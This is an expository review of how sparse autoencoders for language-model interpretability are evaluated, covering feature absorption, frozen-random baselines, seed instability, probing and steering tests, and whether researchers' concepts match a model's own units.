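Makelov and colleagues discuss other ways that features could encode names. One is a general feature for a name's gender plus a small correction for each name. Another places every name in two overlapping groups, so that the two group features together identify it. They think their SAEs learned something closest to the overlapping groups. One latent responded when the answer was any of 23 names, 12 of which start with E, and on web text it fired just before words starting with E. This latent would score poorly against individual names, although it seems to represent something real about spelling.

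### A "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

In *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and his co-authors also study spelling, using the first letter of a word as a label that nobody can dispute. They give Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and record the activation at that word. They train a linear probe for each letter to predict the label from these activations. For each probe, they then choose the latent whose encoder direction is most similar to the probe's and test how well that latent detects the letter.

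No SAE matched the probes. As on SynthSAEBench, a higher L0 gave more recall and less precision. In the first half of the model, the best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50, far below the L0 of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later recommended for the same model. The results also varied from letter to letter, so the choice of concept may change which SAE looks best. The paper warns against inferring a single best L0 from these results.

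Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Latent 1085 also carries the missing information. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short". It therefore adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching off what remained no longer had a significant effect.

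In this last experiment, the model's answer for "short" depends on the same direction that the probe uses for other S words. This makes it harder to defend the SAE by saying that the model treats "short" as a special case. The SAE has put the shared direction into a latent that a person would label "short", and the latent labelled "starts with S" does not activate on that word.

To look for absorption elsewhere, Chanin and his co-authors have to distinguish it from ordinary splitting. Another SAE, for example, has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe that can use both latents does much better than a probe limited to one. This split does little harm because a researcher can easily find the two latents and combine them. In absorption, the probe detects a word's first letter but the first-letter latents don't activate,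 and an apparently unrelated latent contributes the letter's direction and affects the answer. They report absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 didn't eliminate it.

For someone monitoring a model, an inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about both splitting and absorption.

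### Why the general latent stops firing

The cause is easiest to see in the same paper's toy model, which has four perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with four latents. The first feature, which stands for "starts with S", is present on 25% of inputs, and each of the others on 5%. When the features occur independently, the SAE recovers all four perfectly. When the second feature, "short", occurs only if the first is present, the first latent keeps the correct direction but no longer fires when "short" is present, and the second latent's direction becomes the sum of the two features. The other two latents are unaffected.

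When "short" appears, absorption saves as much as the "green circle" latent did in the earlier toy data: the L1 cost falls from 2 to 1.41, with perfect reconstruction either way. Across all inputs, the average L1 cost of these two features falls from 0.30 to

$$0.20\times1+0.05\times1.41\approx0.27,$$

a saving of about 10%.

With colours and shapes, this saving had a drawback whenever green appeared alone. A hierarchy removes that drawback because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the SAE never has to represent "short" alone. "Starts with S" still has its own latent for when it occurs without "short". If the two features were independent, "short" would appear alone in three quarters of its occurrences, and the merged latent would reconstruct it badly.

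Absorption doesn't use up an extra latent either, so it can happen even when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Better training wouldn't prevent it, because the paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Language is full of such hierarchies, because every specific word belongs to more general categories.

### "Actor" as subject, "actor" as object

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy published a comparison with an even more controlled set of concepts. Every sentence has the form "the actor will see the chef", with five possible verbs and 77 occupations that can be subject or object. A concept is a word in a particular role, so "actor as subject" and "actor as object" are different concepts, and there are 159 in all.

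They trained two kinds of SAE on sentence representations from six models: TopK SAEs, which used no labels, and supervised SAEs. Each supervised SAE had 159 latents, each assigned to a concept in advance, and an extra loss term that trained each latent to respond to its concept. The quality score is the AUROC from the first section, averaged over the latents, so 50% is chance. Each TopK latent is scored as a detector of the concept it matched best on the training data.

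| Model | TopK | Supervised | Built from word and role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The TopK scores are hard to interpret. They average over latents rather than concepts, so they don't show how many concepts an SAE found. The TopK SAEs had between 1,024 and 4,096 latents for 159 concepts. An SAE could have a perfect latent for every concept and still lose points for its many other latents, or score well with hundreds of latents for the same few concepts. Zhang and McCoy also selected SAEs differently across models. For the last three models in the table, they picked the TopK SAE with the best quality score on held-out sentences, a score that uses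 the labels. For the first three, they chose by sparsity and reconstruction, which may partly explain why two of those models have the lowest scores.

### Why supervised latents were bound to win

Zhang and McCoy say the lower TopK scores are expected, since those SAEs were trained without concept labels. The supervised SAE's loss includes the same labels used to score it. A low score would have suggested that a linear encoder can't extract the concepts. Its success shows that the activations contain the information and that a latent can represent it when trained to do so.

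A high score doesn't show that the labeled concepts are units of the model, because arbitrary labels could have scored just as well. Suppose a researcher defines a concept as "the subject's job title has an even number of letters". If each of the 77 subjects has its own independent direction in the activations, some linear readout gives 1 for the titles with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A supervised latent for this concept could then score close to 100%, and so could one for any random half of the occupations.

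The supervised SAEs explained more than 96% of the variance in every model, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the sentences vary in only three words and any set of latents that spans the same directions could do about as well. When Zhang and McCoy approximated the three ordinary language models with concepts that are either present or absent, they explained only 64% to 74% of the variance. The supervised SAEs reached about 99% with the same concepts, so their latents must also vary in strength, or fire when their concepts are absent, to fit the rest.

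The SAEs in the last column of the table also have one latent for each of the 159 concepts, but Zhang and McCoy calculated the encoder from separate vectors for words and roles. In their view, the model forms "actor as subject" by combining "actor" with "subject" through a multiplication called a tensor product. These SAEs score about as well as the supervised ones in most of the models. A high score is therefore consistent with either 159 separate units or a smaller set of words and roles that the model combines.

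In their best test of the difference, which doesn't involve SAEs, they left seven occupations out of the subject position during training and seven others out of the object position. They then tried to predict the representations of sentences containing those missing combinations. If "actor as subject" were unrelated to "actor as object", seeing one would not help predict the other. On the three embedding models, the word-and-role approximation explained 95% of the variance for sentences with unseen combinations, compared with 97% for sentences without them. This is fairly good evidence that a word's representations in its two roles share some structure. Using 159 separate labels would hide that structure, however well an SAE matched them.

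## Language models without a known ground truth

The tasks in the previous section were narrow enough for researchers to label every input with the relevant facts. But most SAEs for language models are meant for ordinary text, and nobody can list all the concepts a model needs for that. Researchers therefore rely on measures on which a correct dictionary ought to score well, such as reconstruction quality or whether people can describe the latents. A wrong dictionary might score just as well, and recent studies have tested this with SAEs with random parts.

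### Scores that stand in for ground truth

SAEBench, the main test suite, includes four kinds of score that researchers often take as signs of recovery:

- Reconstruction scores include explained variance and loss recovered.
- For automated interpretability (AutoInterp), one language model describes a latent after reading text that activates it. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on new text.
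- Sparse probing, as before, predicts a labelled attribute, such as a person's profession, from a few latents or just one.
- RAVEL tests causal editing. For example, a researcher copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

Chanin's synthetic tests couldn't cover AutoInterp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real model. They did cover sparse probing, whose scores tracked recovery fairly well but couldn't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. When probes could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored over 99% accuracy on single features within its range, although their MCC scores ran from 0.56 to 0.79.

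The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with different random seeds. For probing with a single latent, differences of less than 0.035 between two SAEs were unreliable. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 lowered the threshold to 0.004.

### Freezing parts of an SAE at random

Korznikov and colleagues, whose synthetic tests appeared earlier, also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some of their parts frozen:

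- A Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions throughout training, while its encoder learns freely.
- A Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE can turn each decoder direction, as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.
- A Frozen Encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions. It learns only how strong a signal each latent needs in order to fire, and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

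If high scores showed that an SAE had found the right decomposition, these versions should score much lower than fully trained SAEs. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on 500 million tokens. Scores in the probing column use one latent per concept.

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | AutoInterp | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
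| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, layer 16: fully trained | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.70 | – | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.43 | – | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.42 | – | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that their baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from two different baselines. The Frozen Decoder got the probing score, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder got the other two, although the main text gives its interpretability score as 0.88.

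"Match" also slightly overstates how well the baselines did. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three runs of each SAE. When the probe could use five latents, the gap on Gemma's layer 12 grew, with trained SAEs scoring 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80.

Still, SAEs with random parts do surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size is one reason, because almost any concept will correlate by chance with some of the 73,728 latents in a Gemma SAE.

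### What the frozen SAEs could still learn

The Soft-Frozen Decoder has the best editing and interpretability scores of the three, but it is also the least random. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the closest of 73,728 random latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given true direction. Turning that latent as far as the method allows could raise this to about 0.67.

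Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can reach a given true direction is less than $10^{-315}$. But this is the chance of an exact match, and every latent can still get partway to a true direction. The Soft-Frozen results therefore show that an SAE can score well without exact recovery, but not that random directions are enough.

Tightening the limit on how far the decoder can turn from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the largest possible cosine with a perpendicular direction from 0.6 to 0.31, but lowers the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. With the same kind of random start and a decoder that can't turn at all, the score is 0.56. Even a small learned component therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

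Probing scores hardly depend on this limit, which isn't surprising because probes use the latents' activation values. These come from the encoder, which learns freely in both SAEs with restricted decoders. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer control for probing. It scored 0.64, against 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing, so it kept about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. It did much worse on AutoInterp, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

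The editing results on Llama are weaker evidence than they seem. The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The trained SAE on Llama scored 0.53, and the one on layer 19 of Gemma scored 0.51. The frozen SAEs came close to the trained ones mainly because editing barely worked for any SAE on Llama or on that layer of Gemma.

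These experiments are good evidence that a high score doesn't prove an SAE has recovered the true features, but weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score. The 113-dataset version of probing would suit this comparison well, because the 0.03 gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is within the noise Chanin measured for single runs of the smaller version.

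They also found that an ordinary, unfrozen SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. An SAE can evidently reach good reconstruction before it has had much chance to find any features.

### SAEs on a transformer with random weights

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses another control, which randomises the language model but not the SAE. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, SAEs trained on random models and on trained ones had similar overall scores in several settings. The scores therefore don't always distinguish what a model has learned from structure present without training.

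That structure probably comes from the text itself. Even a random transformer gives each word its own vector, and some words are common or tend to appear together. An SAE could learn a latent for "Tuesday" from its activations, and AutoInterp would rightly score that latent as easy to describe. The latent would represent something real about the input, but not anything the model had learned to compute.

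SAEs can also pass this control, as they did in tests on board games. They reconstructed most of the board from the trained ChessGPT but almost none of it from a version with random weights. This is probably because the game record doesn't state where each piece is, so the model has to work it out. A concept already visible in a sentence's words is a much weaker test.

### Finding latents by chance

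When a researcher searches thousands of latents for one that tracks sentiment, some will look promising by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method for limiting such false discoveries. The test uses 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model.

For each latent, the method creates a "knockoff", a random copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no information about sentiment beyond what the real latents already provide. A classifier then predicts sentiment from the latents and their copies together. With $\beta_j$ for the classifier's weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ for its weight on the copy, the latent's score is

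$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of latents scoring below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones score above $t$. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1,$$

so that on average at most about 10% of the chosen latents should be false discoveries. It chose 129 of the 512. By this formula, no more than 11 latents can have scored equally far below zero.

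Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. But failing the test doesn't show that a latent is either of these, because a latent for French text should fail a test for sentiment, and a useful latent can fail when others duplicate its information. The guarantee also depends on how closely the copies resemble the latents, but Enkhbayar generates the copies from a normal distribution, while SAE latents are often zero and never negative.

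The method is useful for checking whether a latent is associated with a label. But a latent from a frozen random encoder could also pass if its direction happened to pick up sentiment, so the word "real" in the title overstates what the test can show about feature recovery.

### Different seeds, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs with different random starts learn the same latents, a check related to the one Sharkey and colleagues tried on toy data. According to Chanin's summary, only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs.

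Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove when such agreement should occur. Their theorem compares an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it. As the data grow, the two learn the same directions, provided that:

- both use the same loss and settings
- the average loss on each dataset approaches its true average
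- training gets close to the lowest loss
- every dictionary with the lowest loss contains the same latents.

If two SAEs trained with the same loss and plenty of data still learn different dictionaries, either training stopped short of the best solution or several dictionaries are equally good. In either case, a researcher with one trained SAE can't claim that its dictionary is the only right one.

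The individual latents may still be correct. Suppose a model has 53,000 equally useful features and each of two SAEs has room for 16,000. If each SAE learned a random selection of them perfectly, the two would share only about 30% of their latents. But SAEs tend to learn common features, which should increase the overlap, so random selection is unlikely to be the only reason it is low.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that don't recur between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These latents also lie in low-dimensional subspaces that do recur. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity about the axes rather than noise, much like the earlier toy example where turning a dictionary by 45 degrees left its reconstruction perfect. Two SAEs could find the same plane but divide it along different axes. The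 plane might then be a reasonable unit to study, but a label for a single latent would depend on the random start.

Unstable latents may still be important even though they contribute little. A correct latent for a rare feature also contributes little, as in the long-tailed synthetic data, and a safety researcher may be looking for such a feature.

Perfect stability wouldn't prove that the latents are right either, since the same loss can lead different SAEs to the same wrong latents. In an extreme case, two Frozen Decoder SAEs with the same random start have identical decoders, even though neither learned any of its decoder directions.

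### More data and wider dictionaries

Ghosh and colleagues also tested how much data SAEs need, using four SAE designs and three language models. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched their latents one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents met a strict matching standard after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

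The usual scores changed much less. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, and single-latent probing was about as good. Two SAEs can therefore have almost no closely matching latents and still get nearly the same probing score. This is a problem for using that score as evidence for particular latents, even if we don't know which SAE is closer to the truth.

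AutoInterp scores didn't improve consistently with more data, and smaller datasets sometimes gave higher scores. Keeping activations that were far apart, instead of a random selection, raised the AutoInterp score in 79% of comparisons, though reconstruction got worse.

The width of the dictionary also changes the latents. If an SAE had found a model's basic units, a wider one should keep those latents and add new ones. But existing latents may instead split or change direction, as the latents for "the" and the tests for hedging showed earlier. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. To prefer the latents found at one width, we would need a reason to prefer that width.

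### Do latents make better probes?

A more practical test is whether latents help with a task that researchers already care about. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They trained probes on the latents of public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and compared these probes with logistic regression and four other methods applied directly to the activations.

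For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those. They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the researcher's results on new data.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but performance fell slightly overall. (Adding an option can do harm because a method may do well in validation by luck.) They expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they tried these:

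- Very few training examples, down to two. If an SAE has a clean latent for a concept, a probe should need little data to find it.
- Unequal numbers of examples in the two classes.
- Wrong labels on up to half of the training examples.
- Test data that differ from the training data, for example in another language.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The SAE had a latent that seemed to represent exactly this phrase, but the probe also relied on other latents. The eight latents with the largest differences included one for scientific experiments. Using only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the changed test data by 0.024.

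SAE width had little effect on probe performance, but a higher L0 improved it. Chanin mentions that a Google DeepMind team also got poor results from SAEs on a safety-related probing task. According to the title of its report, the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

This is fairly strong evidence that the SAEs of the time weren't very useful for building probes, but weaker evidence about whether they recovered the model's true features. Even a perfect dictionary might not have a latent for "made the front page", because the model may have no such unit. And if ordinary probes already do well on a concept, a clean latent can't add much.

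Newer SAE designs do better on some probing tests. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), an encoder that compares latents with the activation by cosine similarity raised single-latent probing accuracy on eight SAEBench datasets from 0.667 to 0.808 for the language model Qwen3-8B, with no change in reconstruction. A different design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) also beat existing SAEs on SAEBench's probing test, but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. Running the cosine encoder on those 113 datasets would help test whether better SAEs have reversed the earlier result.

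### Steering with selected latents

In *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) study steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen topic. They are replying to a different benchmark and don't test whether SAEs make better probes, so their paper doesn't contradict these results, although its title may seem to.

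The *AxBench* benchmark compares ways to steer Gemma models and to detect concepts in text. Prompting the model to mention a concept worked best for steering, followed by retraining the model. Simple statistical methods worked best for detection. SAEs lagged behind on both tasks.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that labels written by language models had led researchers to steer with the wrong latents. They instead matched latents to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. If a latent fired on a large enough share of a post's words, they counted that as predicting that the post had a given tag, such as "baseball". They scored these predictions with a version of F1 adjusted for how common each tag is. They then discarded latents with little effect on the model's output and kept the best 50 pairs of latents and tags.

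Steering held the chosen latent at a high value on every word while the model wrote. This worked almost as well as LoRA, which retrains a model through a small set of added weights, but less well than prompting.

The improvement comes partly from an easier test. *AxBench* uses one steering strength for all latents, while Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each pair. They also kept only topics where they had found a good latent. Their results show that some latents chosen with labelled data steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for a topic picked in advance.

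They also suggest that successful steering could confirm a latent's "ground truth" label. Successful steering does show that the latent's direction affects the output, which a correlation can't show. But a composed latent for baseball and American sport in general could also make the model write about baseball, so we can't tell from steering whether the latent is a single feature.

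## Why the researcher's concepts may not be the model's

A claim such as "the model represents sentiment" can mean three different things:

1. Sentiment is readable, so a probe can predict it from the activations.
2. Sentiment is a unit, so the model stores it separately. It isn't just one of the many things someone could compute from what the model stores.
3. Sentiment is used, so the model's output depends on it.

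A successful probe shows only that a concept can be read from the model's activations. Scoring an SAE against a list of concepts also assumes that the model represents each concept as a single unit. If it doesn't, there may be nothing for a single latent to match.

### Four descriptions of two numbers

Suppose a model that rates film reviews stores two numbers, the count of positive words and the count of negative words. A review with three positive words and one negative word gives the activation (3, 1). This activation also gives the total, 4, which measures how opinionated the review is, and the difference, 2, which measures how favourable it is. Anyone who knows the total and the difference can work out the two counts, so both pairs contain the same information. Linear probes can read all four quantities perfectly, so their success doesn't show which pair the model uses as its basic units.

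Suppose the next layer rates the review only by the count of positive words minus the count of negative words. A researcher who thinks the model uses the positive count alone could raise that count from 3 to 5 and see the rating go up, as predicted. But the rating goes up only because the edit also raises the difference. Adding 2 to both counts would leave the rating unchanged, whereas the researcher's explanation predicts that it would rise.

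Which pair an SAE learns depends on the data. If most reviews contain only praise or only criticism, latents for the two counts give the sparsest description. If most reviews mix the two about equally, the activations lie close to a single line, and one latent for the total gives a sparser description. The standard loss has no term for how the model uses an activation, so in this second case the SAE learns a clean, easily labelled latent for a quantity that the next layer ignores.

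Sharkey, the first author of Conjecture's interim report on synthetic data, wrote in a later review of that work that SAEs find separable directions, but "that doesn't necessarily reflect the network's ontology". He thought SAEs probably miss the most functionally relevant features and learn ones that are too fine-grained.

### Addition on five clocks

Researchers can sometimes work out everything a small arithmetic network computes and compare it with the concepts a person would expect. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so the obvious concepts are the numbers and whether the total has wrapped.

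The network turns numbers into angles instead. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Together they make 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network uses five such clocks at once, each with a different frequency $k$. The number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with the standard rules for adding angles. If $a$ and $b$ are at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on one of the clocks, then

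$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\,\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$ by a weighted sum of the terms $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. One term wouldn't be enough to clearly separate the correct answer from the others. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, but at $k=35$ the same wrong answer gets −0.99.

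The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The five cosine terms explain 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and using them in place of the real outputs lowers the error on unseen sums. Removing the five frequencies reduces the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves performance.

A linear probe with a threshold could still detect the obvious concept, "the first number is 37", perfectly. It can compute the sum of $\cos(w_k(a-37))$ over the five clocks, which is 5 when $a$ is 37 and lower for every other number.

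An SAE would probably learn that concept too. The paper doesn't train one, but a short calculation supports this guess. It uses the vectors with which the network first represents each number, and assumes that all five circles have radius 1. An SAE with one latent for each of the 113 numbers can reconstruct every vector perfectly, with an L1 penalty of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$. Latents for the cosines and sines can do so too, but about ten of them are active each time, and the average penalty is about 6.4. The loss is therefore lower with the 113 latents, which have obvious labels but don't reveal how the network adds.

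Those latents would still match true features in one sense, because the numbers generated the activations, even though the network computes with something else.

Training can also produce mechanisms other than the clocks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task, and argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. If the mechanism can change with the training settings, a list of units that is correct for one network may be wrong for another.

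### Multiplication that looked messy

When researchers looked for the same kind of clocks in modular multiplication, the network seemed to use every frequency. Earlier work took this as a sign of a different, less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes it to the researchers' choice of basis.

For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. To multiply 2 by 4, we can write them as $3^2$ and $3^4$ and add the exponents. This gives $3^6$, which is 1, the same as 8 modulo 7. Multiplication becomes addition once we label each of these numbers by its exponent, also called its discrete logarithm. When the paper analyses the network with these labels, only a few frequencies matter and the neurons fall into clear groups.

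The network hadn't changed, only the labels, as with "mine" and "yours" in OthelloGPT.

### Two accounts of the same network

Researchers can also disagree about the units even after studying every weight. In one case, a network with one hidden layer has to combine two permutations (reorderings) of five items into the single permutation that has the same effect. There are 120 permutations of five items.

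*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and compose permutations by multiplying their matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same model and setting in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". In their account, the neurons check simpler facts, such as whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. It does so exactly when the place where the first permutation puts item 1 matches the place from which the second fills place 5. A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation and the opposite values for the other. The values for these two places add up to zero only if the places match. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of item and place, and together they identify the combined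 permutation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. One of the matrix representations is four-dimensional, and five evenly spaced vectors in that space stand for the five items. Multiplying these vectors by a permutation's matrix only rearranges them. So the matrices and the facts about items are closely related, and each earlier paper had described part of the same mechanism.

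Wu and colleagues test explanations by turning them into proofs. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation should make the program faster than trying every input without making the guarantee much weaker. With their explanation, the program ran three times as fast and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. With the earlier explanations alone, it could not produce a useful guarantee faster than trying every input.

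Stander and colleagues had already supported their account with causal experiments. An explanation can evidently pass these tests and still be incomplete, even for a network this small. If someone had trained an SAE on this network in 2023, its score would have depended on which paper's list of features they used.

### Chess concepts that experts lacked

So far, the researchers knew the mathematics behind the network's units, but a very capable model may also have concepts that no person has thought of. The best-known candidate for such a model is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing against itself. According to Nanda and colleagues, a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero does pick up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

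In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They extracted directions from its activations and kept the ones that seemed new compared with human games and could be taught to another network. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving such positions.

Four players are a small sample, and their improvement shows that the concepts can be taught, not that AlphaZero stores each one as a unit. Still, a benchmark based on textbook ideas such as forks and pins would give an SAE no credit for finding the concepts taught to the players.

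### What learning without labels still assumes

The design of SAEs limits the kinds of concept they can find, even though nobody gives them a list of concepts. Shi and colleagues list five assumptions: features are linear, each is one-dimensional, few are present at once, each belongs to a single layer, and the data allow only one correct dictionary.

The clocks in the modular-addition network violate two of these assumptions. Each clock needs two dimensions, and all five are present on every input. A feature that is always present adds to the sparsity penalty on every input, so training may leave it in the reconstruction error.

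Similar circles exist in language models. Engels and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing just the circular part of an activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer's activation. Engels and colleagues think this shows that the circle contains enough information for the task, but not that the model computes with it. GPT-2 Small has a clean circle of days but answers only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly, so a clean circle doesn't show that a model can use it for the task.

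Even the circle of months may not be a single feature. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the months could be twelve separate features that share too few dimensions for each to have its own.

In either case, an SAE tends to cover a curve with many local latents. Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that explained variance kept rising as they used more latents, even when there were far more latents than dimensions occupied by the curve. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs used some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. A person could label each of these latents correctly without noticing that they belong to one curve.

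*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) shows more generally that each SAE design builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activations, and that a design fails on concepts that violate its assumptions. Switching to another design can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others.

### What an edit can show

Interventions are the best evidence that a model uses something. Their main weakness, as the film-review example shows, is that editing one quantity usually changes others too, and a successful result supports every account that predicts it. The most useful edits are those for which rival accounts predict different results.

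An edit can also push the model into a state it never reaches by itself, even if the researcher keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place, as the first section described. Shi and colleagues report an example from image generators, where Cassano and colleagues used SAE latents to erase concepts. At a typical strength, between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Between 43% and 61% of the edited images had visible flaws, compared with 1% or 2% without edits. Using the latents only to find the affected parts of the image, and then replacing those parts, caused far less damage, so the latents did locate the concepts.

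Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls:

- Make an edit that should have no effect.
- Make an equally large edit in another direction.
- Use replacement values that occur naturally.
- Measure what else changes.

These controls make it more credible that the edit itself caused the result. To explain what the model does without the edit, researchers also need to test the proposed path from the concept to the output.

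### An audit of 22 matched features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) applied such a test to features with known directions. In its headline result, 17 of 22 matched latents failed a causal check, but this is much weaker evidence than it sounds because the SAE was deliberately weak. The study is also small and unreviewed, and was done by an independent researcher.

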